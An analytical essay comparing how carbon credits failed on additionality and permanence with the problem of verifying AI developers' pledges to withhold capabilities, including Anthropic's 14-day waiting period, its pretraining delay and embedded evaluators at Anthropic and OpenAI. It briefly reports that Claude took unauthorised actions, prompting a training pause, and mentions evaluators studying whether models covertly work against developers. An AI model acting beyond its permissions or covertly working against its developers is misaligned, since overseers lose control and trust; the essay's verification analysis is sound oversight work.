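# Verifying withheld AI capabilities: the permanence and additionality problems

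## How carbon credits failed on additionality and permanence

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes promise not to have, or not to use, a capability they could have. These promises take four main forms. A developer may delete a model's weights, the numbers produced in training that, with the code to run them, make up the model. It may use unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove particular data, knowledge or skills. It may withhold a finished model from some or all users. Or it may make a pause pledge, a promise to stop or delay training or research, either now or when a stated condition is met.

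Developers train large models in stages, starting with pretraining, which is the most general stage and uses large amounts of data. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good outputs), then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so it can transfer skills without anyone copying the weights. Both fine-tuning and distillation can be used to restore a capability that a developer has given up.

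All four promises are hard to check because they concern something that will not happen. Nobody can inspect a model that a developer didn't train. Carbon markets have sold similar promises for about three decades, long enough for researchers to go back and measure the results. The carbon researchers cited below do not draw the analogy to AI themselves, but two of their questions apply to it fairly well. Would the result have happened anyway, and how long does it last? The first question is a problem for a developer that deletes a model it had already planned to scrap, and the second is a problem for one that pauses for three months and then catches up.

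### What a carbon credit claims

A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Broekhoff, Conley and Patnaik (2026), in *Project-Based Carbon Credit Markets*, a Brookings Institution paper, describe the usual route. A project developer, such as a forest owner or a builder of wind farms, applies to a crediting programme. An auditor checks the project against the programme's rules, the programme issues credits, and a buyer eventually "retires" them, usually to cancel out emissions of its own. Programmes have issued more than 5.9 billion credits since 2005. The sum behind each batch is short:

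credited reduction = baseline emissions − project emissions − displacement

It holds on condition that the result lasts.

The baseline is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project, and project emissions are the actual emissions with it. Displacement, which carbon markets call leakage, is the part of the avoided activity that moves to another place or actor, as when a timber company that can't log one forest logs another. A reduction is additional if it would not have happened without the money from credits. Its permanence is how long it lasts before a reversal, such as a forest fire, undoes it. Over-crediting means counting a larger reduction than the project achieved.

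In an invented example, an owner has a forest of 10,000 hectares, and each cleared hectare releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Without credits, the owner would clear 100 hectares over ten years and release 40,000 tonnes. The owner signs up for credits and changes nothing, so project emissions are also 40,000 tonnes, and with an accurate baseline the formula gives zero credits. If the owner instead takes the baseline from land beside a highway, where farmers clear five times as much, the baseline becomes 200,000 tonnes and the owner receives 160,000 credits without reducing emissions.

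Now suppose the project does some good. The owner clears 50 hectares instead of 100, which saves 20,000 tonnes, and the programme issues 180,000 credits, or nine for each tonne saved. If half of the avoided clearing then moves to a neighbour's land, the real saving falls to 10,000 tonnes. A careful auditor deducts the 10,000 tonnes that moved, which leaves 170,000 credits, or 17 for each tonne saved. Measuring the other terms carefully does little when the baseline is wrong, and nobody can observe the baseline.

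### The evidence on additionality

Wind power is a good test case because a few facts about a site largely determine whether a wind farm is profitable. The largest crediting programme was the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which the United Nations ran under the Kyoto Protocol. Under a CDM rule, the developer calculated a project's rate of return with and without credit revenue, and the project passed if its return exceeded a benchmark only with that revenue. But the developer supplied the numbers, and officials could not verify them.

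*Do carbon offsets offset carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing wind farms instead of estimating their returns. It uses data on 1,346 Indian wind farms, 476 of them with CDM approval, to find approved farms that were larger, windier and closer to a grid connection than a farm built in the same state and year without credits. If the worse project was worth building without credits, the better one was too. In Gujarat in 2011, for example, a 91.8-megawatt farm was built at Jangi with CDM support. That same year, a developer built a 7.5-megawatt farm without it ten miles away at Surajbari, on a less windy site three miles farther from the nearest substation.

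Calel and colleagues found 257 approved farms with an inferior, unsupported counterpart of this kind, and those farms held 52 per cent of the credits approved for Indian wind power. That figure is a lower bound, because the method misses any needless subsidy that lacks an obvious comparison. Approving projects by lottery would have sent fewer credits to such farms. The other approved farms could in theory have made up for the loss by prompting further wind projects, but they would have to be responsible for half of all the wind capacity that India built outside the programme, which is unlikely.

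Additionality is harder to judge for forest projects, because it depends on how much clearing a project prevented. Many of the disputed projects, known as REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), set their baselines by extending past deforestation into the future. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) instead compared deforestation at 27 project sites in six tropical countries, after the projects began, with "synthetic controls", weighted blends of unprotected areas whose earlier deforestation had tracked that of each site. Of the 26 sites that passed the checks of fit, six showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. Eighteen projects had disclosed enough about their baselines for their credits to be counted. They had expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020, of which an estimated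 5.4 million, or 6 per cent, matched a real reduction, according to the University of Cambridge's *Millions of carbon credits are generated by overestimating forest preservation*.

Government action after 2004 cut deforestation across the Brazilian Amazon, so baselines based on earlier years probably credited projects with reductions the state had achieved. But West and colleagues found no comparable national fall in the six countries they studied. They attributed the overstated baselines there to poor forecasting, rules that fixed a baseline for ten years, and possibly deliberate inflation.

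A group with ties to the industry called for the retraction or heavy revision of West's paper in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023). Several of them work for the firm Space Intelligence, and one belongs to an advisory group at Verra, whose standard certified the projects. Their most serious objection is that errors in satellite maps make projects look less effective than they are. If a map detects a share R_d of true clearing and wrongly marks a share R_f of standing forest as cleared, the measured difference in clearing between two sites of equal size is the true difference multiplied by (R_d − R_f). With rates from a study of drier African countries, 0.19 and 0.08, a project that stopped all clearing would seem to have stopped 11 per cent of it. With the mapmakers' own rates for wet tropical forest, 0.83 and 0.002,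 it would seem to have stopped 83 per cent.

Mitchard and colleagues also found that some comparison areas were poor matches for the projects. Three of the four comparison areas for one rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo lay in savanna woodland. They also found two calculation errors, and they estimate that correcting these raises the projects' overall effectiveness from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent. This correction hardly helps the industry's case, though the satellite objection would help it a great deal if it held everywhere.

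Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, tested that objection while pooling six evaluations of 44 projects. West is a co-author, so the test is not fully independent. Inside the project areas, a public satellite map showed median clearing of 0.26 per cent a year, compared with 0.17 per cent on the projects' own maps, so the public map was not missing deforestation that the projects had caught. The test is incomplete, because it used a different map from West's and the projects had not reported the figures needed for a similar check on their reference areas. Still, evaluations that used several different maps all found over-crediting.

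The choice of reference area explains more of the over-crediting. Among 17 projects that published maps of their reference areas, those areas were generally easier to reach and less forested than the projects. For one project in Peru, the reference area was 13.8 hours' travel away on average, compared with 25.5 hours for the project itself. Accessible forest is more likely to be cleared, so using it as the baseline can overstate how much deforestation a project prevented. Across all the credits assessed, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates support (95 per cent confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). The average ratio per project was lower, about 4, because a handful of very large issuers account for much of the excess.

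Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) looked beyond forests and wind farms in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, which combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. Their analysis covers 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. They estimate that less than 16 per cent of these represented real emission reductions, though the results vary a good deal by project type.

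| Project type | Share of credits that matched real reductions | A main source of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power (China) | No significant reduction | The farms were viable without credits |
| Improved forest management (US) | No significant reduction | Owners enrolled land that they already logged lightly |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Generous assumptions about stove use and fuel savings |
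| Destruction of SF6, an industrial greenhouse gas | 16% | Plants made more waste gas once destroying it earned credits |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Baselines too high |
| Destruction of HFC-23, another such gas | 68% | Plants made more waste gas once destroying it earned credits |

Probst and colleagues count a project type with no statistically significant effect as having achieved nothing, which is a little harsh, but they also leave out later reversals and double counting, both of which would lower the total. Their market-wide estimate looks accurate to within a factor of about two. Estimates for single projects are much less reliable, so we can know that the market over-credits without knowing which sellers did. When two research teams separately evaluated the same 26 forest projects, their estimates of the overall share achieved were within a factor of two of each other, at 10.5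 and 18.5 per cent, but their results for individual projects correlated at only 0.4.

*Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) reviews the wider literature and reports errors of a similar size, often a factor of five to ten or more. The review also covers displacement, in which logging moves elsewhere because demand for timber remains after one owner stops. Published estimates of the share displaced through the market are typically above 70 per cent, yet of 86 forest projects in Colombia, Indonesia and Peru, 29 claimed no displacement and another 28 deducted a median of 6 per cent. The CDM had stricter oversight than any other programme of its time, with several rounds of review by different bodies, but a 2016 analysis for the European Commission still found that 85 per cent of the projects it covered had a low likelihood of delivering reductions that were additional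 and not overestimated.

### Buffer pools and fire

Even a real reduction can be reversed. Fossil carbon dioxide affects the atmosphere for hundreds to thousands of years, but a forest used to offset it could burn next summer and release its stored carbon. California law requires offsets to be permanent but doesn't define the word, and the state's regulator has interpreted it as 100 years. To cover reversals in forests over that period, the regulator keeps a buffer pool of unsold credits that it can cancel.

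Each forest project contributes between 8.7 and 19.2 per cent of its credits to the pool. Wildfire risk accounts for 2 to 4 percentage points of this contribution, disease and insects for 3, other natural catastrophes for 3, and financial and management risks such as bankruptcy for the rest. When a project loses carbon for reasons outside the owner's control, the regulator cancels one pool credit for each tonne lost. Any credit in the pool can cover any such loss, whatever the cause. As long as the pool has credits left, every credit already sold can still be claimed as permanent.

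Badgley and colleagues (2022), in *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, asked whether the pool was large enough. By January 2022 projects had contributed about 31.0 million credits, some 19 per cent of them for wildfire. Fires had burned through six projects. Two had official loss figures, and the researchers estimated losses for the other four from maps of burn severity, using a cautious and a less cautious set of assumptions. In less than a decade, fire had cost the pool nearly a fifth of its credits, equal to at least 95 per cent of the credits set aside to cover fire for a century. A single tree disease, sudden oak death, could use up the whole contribution for disease and insects. The researchers knew of no explicit analysis that justified the contribution rates, and journalists who interviewed the designers thought the rates may have been educated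 guesses.

The losses continued, and Badgley (2023) put them at nearly a third of the buffer pool (*Nearly a third of California's forest offset buffer pool*). *California's shrinking buffer pool* (Badgley, 2024) reported official data showing that the pool then shrank by more than 3.4 million credits in one quarter and 0.97 million in the next. *Increasingly active wildfire seasons threaten the sustainability of forest-backed carbon offset programs* (Badgley, 2024) reported that a record number of the programme's forests burned in 2024.

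A buffer pool is a form of insurance, which works best when losses are independent and insurers have priced them from experience. Forest losses are often not independent, because hot, dry years threaten many forests at once. The pool also consists of the same kind of credits that it guarantees, so over-crediting weakens the pool too. The forests also need continued monitoring. Broekhoff and colleagues note that programmes require monitoring and compensation for anywhere from 5 to 100 years. They also note that researchers still disagree over whether openly temporary storage deserves some value of its own.

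### Why the errors ran in one direction

Of the 18 forest projects whose baselines West and colleagues could compare, 16 had forecast far more deforestation than the comparison sites indicated, which led to too many credits, and one had forecast too little. Honest mistakes would have been more evenly split between too many credits and too few, and would have largely cancelled out for a buyer of a large bundle.

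Financial incentives explain much of this. The seller chooses the baseline, often from a menu of approved methods, and in many programmes project developers also draft the methods. The seller usually pays the auditor too, a conflict of interest that outside evaluators of AI models can also face. Romm and colleagues describe an extreme case from Joint Implementation, a sister programme of the CDM, where host countries chose and paid the auditing firms. Bureau Veritas gained market share over time and audited the projects behind 78 per cent of all the credits. In a random sample, 77 per cent of the projects it approved had made implausible claims of additionality, compared with 12 per cent of those approved by other auditors.

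Buyers of carbon credits have less reason to insist on quality than buyers of steel, who have to build something with what they buy. Credit buyers mostly need the certificate, which counts as one tonne whatever the project's real effect on emissions, and generous counting keeps certificates cheap. The registries that issue certificates earn a fee on each one. Between 2020 and 2023, 87 per cent of the credits retired by the 20 companies that retired the most came from project types with a higher risk of over-crediting.

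The errors would lean towards over-crediting even if everyone were honest. Suppose five forest owners would each clear 50 hectares and five would each clear 150, and a regulator gives all ten a baseline of 100 hectares, which is exactly right on average. The light clearers can join, change nothing, and collect credits for 50 hectares each. The heavy clearers would have to spare 50 hectares before earning anything, so they stay out, and every credit issued is false. Economists call this adverse selection, and something close to it happened in California's programme. A study of 90 forest projects, included by Probst and colleagues, found that the enrolled land had been harvested more lightly for decades than the average land used to set the baseline.

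### The defence, and what reform can repair

Defenders of forest credits fairly argue that "bad credits" need not mean "bad projects", as Julia Jones puts it in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*, though this supports the projects more than the credits. In the synthesis by Swinfield and colleagues, which Jones co-wrote, 36 of the 44 projects lost less forest than their controls, but the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. Forest conservation is also short of an estimated $216 billion a year, and a collapse of the credit market takes money away from projects that work. Tom Swinfield, quoted by the Cambridge Centre for Carbon Credits, says forest projects attract criticism partly because outsiders can evaluate them from satellite images. Other kinds of credit have had less scrutiny and are not necessarily sounder.

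All of this is a good argument for paying to protect forests, but the credits still fail as offsets, because a buyer who emits nearly eleven tonnes for each tonne saved has not cancelled out its emissions. Some observers suggest that buyers pay for projects without claiming to cancel their own emissions, but few have done so yet.

Broekhoff and colleagues are fairly hopeful about the credits themselves. They think sound methods and better governance can deal with adverse selection, perverse incentives and conflicts of interest. (Broekhoff advises a rating agency and the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market under paid contracts with his employer.) Some of these reforms have begun. The Integrity Council now labels credits that meet its principles, and labelled credits sell at a premium. New United Nations rules under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement require downward adjustments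 to baselines and continuous monitoring of reversal risk, and the first credits under them appeared in early 2026. But a label covers a method, and a bad project can pass under a good method, so private agencies have started to rate individual projects.

Crediting programmes serve several aims at once, a problem that Broekhoff and colleagues find harder to fix. Strict tests exclude some good projects along with the bad, reduce the supply of credits and raise costs for regulated polluters, so many programmes have settled for lenient tests.

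Swinfield and colleagues want a more basic change. They argue that using assessors with no stake in the result is critical but not enough, and that programmes should certify a reduction only after it has happened, measured against credible comparison areas. West and colleagues favour a similar approach but acknowledge that a good comparison area may not exist, that someone may tamper with it, and that it may not last through a long project.

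Romm and colleagues are more pessimistic. They regard the quality problems of many popular project types as intractable, and would keep offsets only for the few types that avoid the worst of them, including landfill gas capture and certain technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Additionality is comparatively easy to show for engineered removal, because there are very few reasons to run such a plant except to sell the credits. But in 2025 engineered removals made up only 0.05 per cent of the credits that the four largest independent programmes issued.

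## Stating an AI commitment so that it can be checked

A carbon credit specifies a project, a quantity and a period, so researchers could check years later whether the forest matched what was claimed. AI developers mostly state their commitments in general terms. By late 2025, twelve of them had published safety frameworks, which describe how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

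Some of these frameworks depend on terms that only the developer can apply. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with a "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent, so companies could improve their scores considerably without inventing new practices.

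Those scores cover risk management as a whole, and the researchers acknowledge that a young field may naturally start with low scores. Their more relevant finding here is that the commitments were worded so vaguely that an outsider would struggle to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

### The parts of a checkable claim

A commitment is checkable if someone who distrusts the developer can say beforehand what would count as a breach. That requires six pieces of information, and a gap in any of them can let the developer do what everyone thought it had promised not to do without breaching the commitment.

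- What the developer gives up. "We deleted the model" could refer to one file, or to every backup, unfinished version and distilled copy.
- Who goes without it. A company can keep a model from the public while its own researchers use it every day.
- When the commitment starts and stops, given as dates or as events that an outsider can observe.
- Which exceptions apply, such as safety testing or a government customer.
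- What ends the commitment early, and with how much notice. If the company can drop a promise by editing a web page, it has told the public little more than its current plans.
- What observation would show a breach, and who is in a position to make it.

A commitment with a deadline is still hard to check if the event that starts the deadline period is ambiguous or hidden from outsiders. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of a new model's risks when it "publicly" deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. In *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a critic argued that the company had missed this duty for its model Mythos. The argument depended on what counts as public deployment. For models used internally, Anthropic has 30 days from the day it determines that the model is in scope.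 Outsiders can't see when it makes that determination or whether it has delayed doing so.

### Why a negative is hard to prove

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report on agreements between states, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the party that must demonstrate its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. They list an asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. If a Prover claims that no copies of a deleted model exist, one surviving copy refutes the claim, but an inspector who searches a data centre and finds none has learned only about that data centre on that day.

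Some arithmetic shows how far clean inspections can go. Let p be the probability, before any inspection, that a developer has hidden a copy, and let d be the chance that a single inspection would find it. After n clean inspections, the probability that a hidden copy exists is

p(1 − d)^n / [p(1 − d)^n + (1 − p)]

With invented values of 10 per cent for p and 50 per cent for d, one clean inspection lowers the probability to 5.3 per cent, and five lower it to about 0.3 per cent. The formula assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of finding the copy. If the copy is on a server that the developer never shows to anyone, d is zero, and the probability is still 10 per cent after five clean inspections.

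A Verifier can do better by asking the developer for a positive claim, such as that it stored the weights in nine listed places and has wiped all nine, rather than a promise that no copies exist. Inspectors can check that each place has been wiped. The remaining doubt is whether the list is complete, which purchase records or staff interviews can help to test. Harack and colleagues point out that all verification tools are imperfect, so a Verifier often has to combine tools that compensate for one another's weaknesses.

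An AI commitment is in one respect easier to check than a forest carbon credit. A hidden copy or a secret training run actually exists, and at least a few people probably know about it, whereas a forest baseline describes what would have happened without the carbon project.

### Anthropic's 14-day waiting period

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a commitment to delay using new AI models to improve later ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. For 14 days "after training" each new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will keep it out of "research aimed at improving" what later models can do. Amodei calls this an experiment. Anthropic may lengthen the period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic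 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for legislation.

The number of days is the clearest part of the commitment, and most of the other words need a definition before anyone could check it. Critics have nevertheless focused on the number of days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that even six generations of models would add up to only 84 days, while Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the effect small but "non-negligible".

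The frontier in "advances the frontier" could be Anthropic's own or the whole industry's, and a model could advance it on one test or on an average of many. If the frontier is the industry's, a model that beats all of Anthropic's others but trails a competitor's would be exempt, even though it would speed up Anthropic's research just as much. The commitment also doesn't specify who decides whether a model advances the frontier, so in practice Anthropic does.

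"After training" is ambiguous because training has stages. If the 14 days start when pretraining ends, they could run out while the model is still in post-training and not yet much use to a researcher. If they start when post-training ends, researchers could work with unfinished versions for weeks beforehand without breaking the commitment.

The hardest phrase to check is "aimed at", because it describes a purpose. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei notes that AI companies have used models for years to do mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. Filtering data improves future models, but an engineer could honestly call it routine maintenance. Safety research raises the same problem, because a better way to catch a model cheating during training may also make the training work better. Even if everyone agreed on the purpose, Anthropic could keep researchers away from the new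 model and give them a smaller one distilled from it.

A testable version might read like this, with details invented for illustration:

> A covered model is any model, finished or unfinished, that scores at least two points above Anthropic's previous best on a named index. Anthropic will run the index at least weekly during every large training run. From the first such score until 14 full days after the last training step, Anthropic's staff and contractors will use the model, and any model trained on its outputs, only through accounts on a list that an outside evaluator holds. They will use those accounts only to continue the covered model's own training and to test its safety and security. Anthropic will log every use and give the evaluator the logs. Any other use, and any use missing from the logs, is a breach. Anthropic may add exceptions or end the commitment only after 30 days' public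 notice, and neither step affects models already covered. For each covered model, the evaluator will publish a finding of "kept", "broken" or "unable to tell".

The main change is that access is now denied by default. A log can record which account used the model much more reliably than it can record why, so the evaluator has to judge purpose only for the few accounts on the list. Because changes to the commitment don't apply to models it already covers, Anthropic can't cancel it halfway through a waiting period.

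This version blocks harmless work, such as drafting a press release, and Anthropic would have fair reasons to ask for more exceptions. The index is also vulnerable to manipulation, because a developer can tune a model to raise or lower its test score. And the claim that no use is missing from the logs is itself a negative claim, so the evaluator still needs a way to detect unlogged use.

### What each kind of evidence can show

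The evidence available to a Verifier ranges from the company's word to near-proof. The order below, from weakest to strongest, is a rough judgement, and a single well-placed whistleblower could provide better evidence than a year of meetings.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | What the developer promised, and when | Whether it is true or complete |
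| Signed certification | That a named person or company accepts responsibility for the claim | Whether the signer knew the facts |
| Documents and logs | What happened on the systems that keep records | Whether the records are complete |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Intentions, and work that nobody recorded | Little, if nobody comes forward |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether records, staff accounts and tests agree | Anything outside the agreed scope |
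| Technical proof | What particular hardware did or did not run | Hardware outside the system |

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much a document can add to a public statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the published version with the one that METR read in private. The published version said that AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence may have been accurate, but it made Anthropic sound more certain than it was.

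Developers have a reason to word such commitments carefully when they sign them or are legally bound by them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the law doesn't make the promise any clearer, and a court would also have trouble deciding what "sufficiently minimized" means.

Documents that staff wrote before anyone asked for them are usually better evidence than answers they prepared for an inspector. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received both, and it also interviewed key employees. Interviews matter most for detecting hidden copies or unlogged runs, because a person may know about one that no record shows. But if only three people would know, and they have a lot to lose, their silence is weak evidence that no such copy or run exists.

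Technical proof could remove much of this dependence on people. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that with serious effort and special hardware they could within about five years. For now, the findings of embedded evaluators are probably the best evidence a developer can offer.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

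An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. When Amodei proposed the arrangement in September 2026, he gave the evaluators the job of verifying commitments and called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", in a passage quoted in Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

Anthropic announced the first such team on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff work with company equipment and can use internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. METR publishes its own results, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require some redactions.

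METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers to speed up. METR did have the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The assessment came out before Anthropic announced the waiting period, so it does not test it.

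OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access, but the pilot that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, and Mowshowitz (2026) describes their tasks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the insides of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. None of these tasks is to check a promise to withhold something.

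Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read selected tests and transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce warns that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

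Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. That term would defeat the purpose if the commitment were to hold back a model, because a model withheld from everyone outside the developer is internal-only. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee could learn of a breach without the public finding out.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and plans two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to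 the agreement.

*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of their agreement as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the limits on Apollo's access could leave it unable to reach a definitive finding. Whoever is right, the two sides disagreed about what their signed agreement covered, much as they might over an undefined commitment.

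### How independent the evaluators are

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself. That seems a fair description of the formal position, but METR did publish that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, which suggests that it is not simply doing the company a favour.

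Amodei and Gyges draw other comparisons, but AI evaluators can also be compared with carbon auditors, whom carbon sellers usually pay. The evaluators seem somewhat more financially independent. METR received free use of Anthropic's models for its assessment but no other payment, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

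An AI developer chooses its evaluator, much as a carbon seller chooses its auditor, and also controls what the evaluator sees. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, even if the developer doesn't pay it. Over time, developers could also favour the more lenient evaluators. Amodei's proposed legislation would make embedded evaluators mandatory, which would stop a developer from dismissing them all, but the law would also have to specify who chooses them.

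Researchers caught much of the over-crediting in carbon markets because they could check the auditors' verdicts against satellite images and public records. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can rework an estimate from evidence that Anthropic has redacted, so a second team would need the same access as METR to find any mistake METR made there.

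## Estimating what would have happened without the commitment

A well-worded commitment can still be a promise to do what the developer was going to do anyway. Checking this requires a baseline, which is in one way harder to estimate for AI than for forests. Forestry researchers could compare a project with similar land outside it, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they watch one another closely. If one slows down and another follows, the follower can't serve as a control.

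That leaves the developer's own plans and records. It is best to set the baseline before the developer announces anything, because a company that expects praise for a delay can schedule an optimistic date and then "postpone" it to the date it always intended. A developer could avoid that suspicion by giving an outside evaluator its training schedule every quarter, whether or not it is considering a commitment. Some developers might inflate a schedule they know an evaluator will keep, but after a few quarters the evaluator could see how often their runs start on time.

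The assessor usually arrives after the announcement and has to reconstruct the plan from records that staff wrote for other purposes. For example, an engineer reserves chips for 20 November because they want to use them, without considering how restrained the company will look in December.

The result should be a range, because the records will rarely point to a single date. For a delayed training run the sum is:

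additional delay = actual start − baseline start

The baseline start is the planned date plus the usual slippage, or the earliest date on which the run was possible, whichever is later.

In a hypothetical case, a company planned to start a run on 20 November and now says it will start on 1 January, 42 days later. Its past runs started anywhere from on time to 30 days late, and the chips for this run were in use for other work until 5 December. Without the commitment, a run with no other delays would have started on 5 December, when the chips became free, so the commitment added 27 days. A run that was 30 days late would have started on 20 December, so the commitment added 12. The company can honestly say that it moved the start date by six weeks, but the commitment accounts for only 12 to 27 days of that delay.

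### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the essay that announced the 14-day waiting period, Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its makers intend) than it had at the time, and it wanted the extra weeks mainly to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that neither a safety or security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

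*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) wrongly described a pause in releasing the model, which Anthropic had not yet begun to pretrain. Anthropic separately delayed the general release of some other new models because its classifiers for catching misuse were not yet good enough. It also limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued.

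Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to alignment and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay", according to a footnote that Rojas quotes.

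The exact length of the delay is unclear because Amodei gave months instead of dates. "From November to January" could cover as many as 91 days, and the minimum of 42 days comes only from the phrase "at least six weeks". Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not "satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, 2026), and only Anthropic can say whether it is satisfied.

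### The earlier plan

Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, the last day of the month in which the run was due to start, so no outsider could set a baseline beforehand. Earlier signs of a slowdown also make the November start date harder to interpret. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities must improve more slowly. If Anthropic chose the start date after that essay, the date may already have allowed for some slowing. If it chose the date earlier, some slippage was likely by November.

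Anthropic had also paused some training by the start of September, after its model Claude took unauthorised actions (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, pretraining researchers took on security tasks, and each reassigned team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work. If the pretraining researchers were still on those tasks in November, the run would have started late even without a new decision.

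Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asked whether anyone could know if the delay was "safety-washing". Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would spend the weeks on post-training, as it normally would. The public record fits this suggestion about as well as it fits Amodei's account. Anthropic released new models in September, October and November and was holding others back for more work, so it had other uses for its chips.

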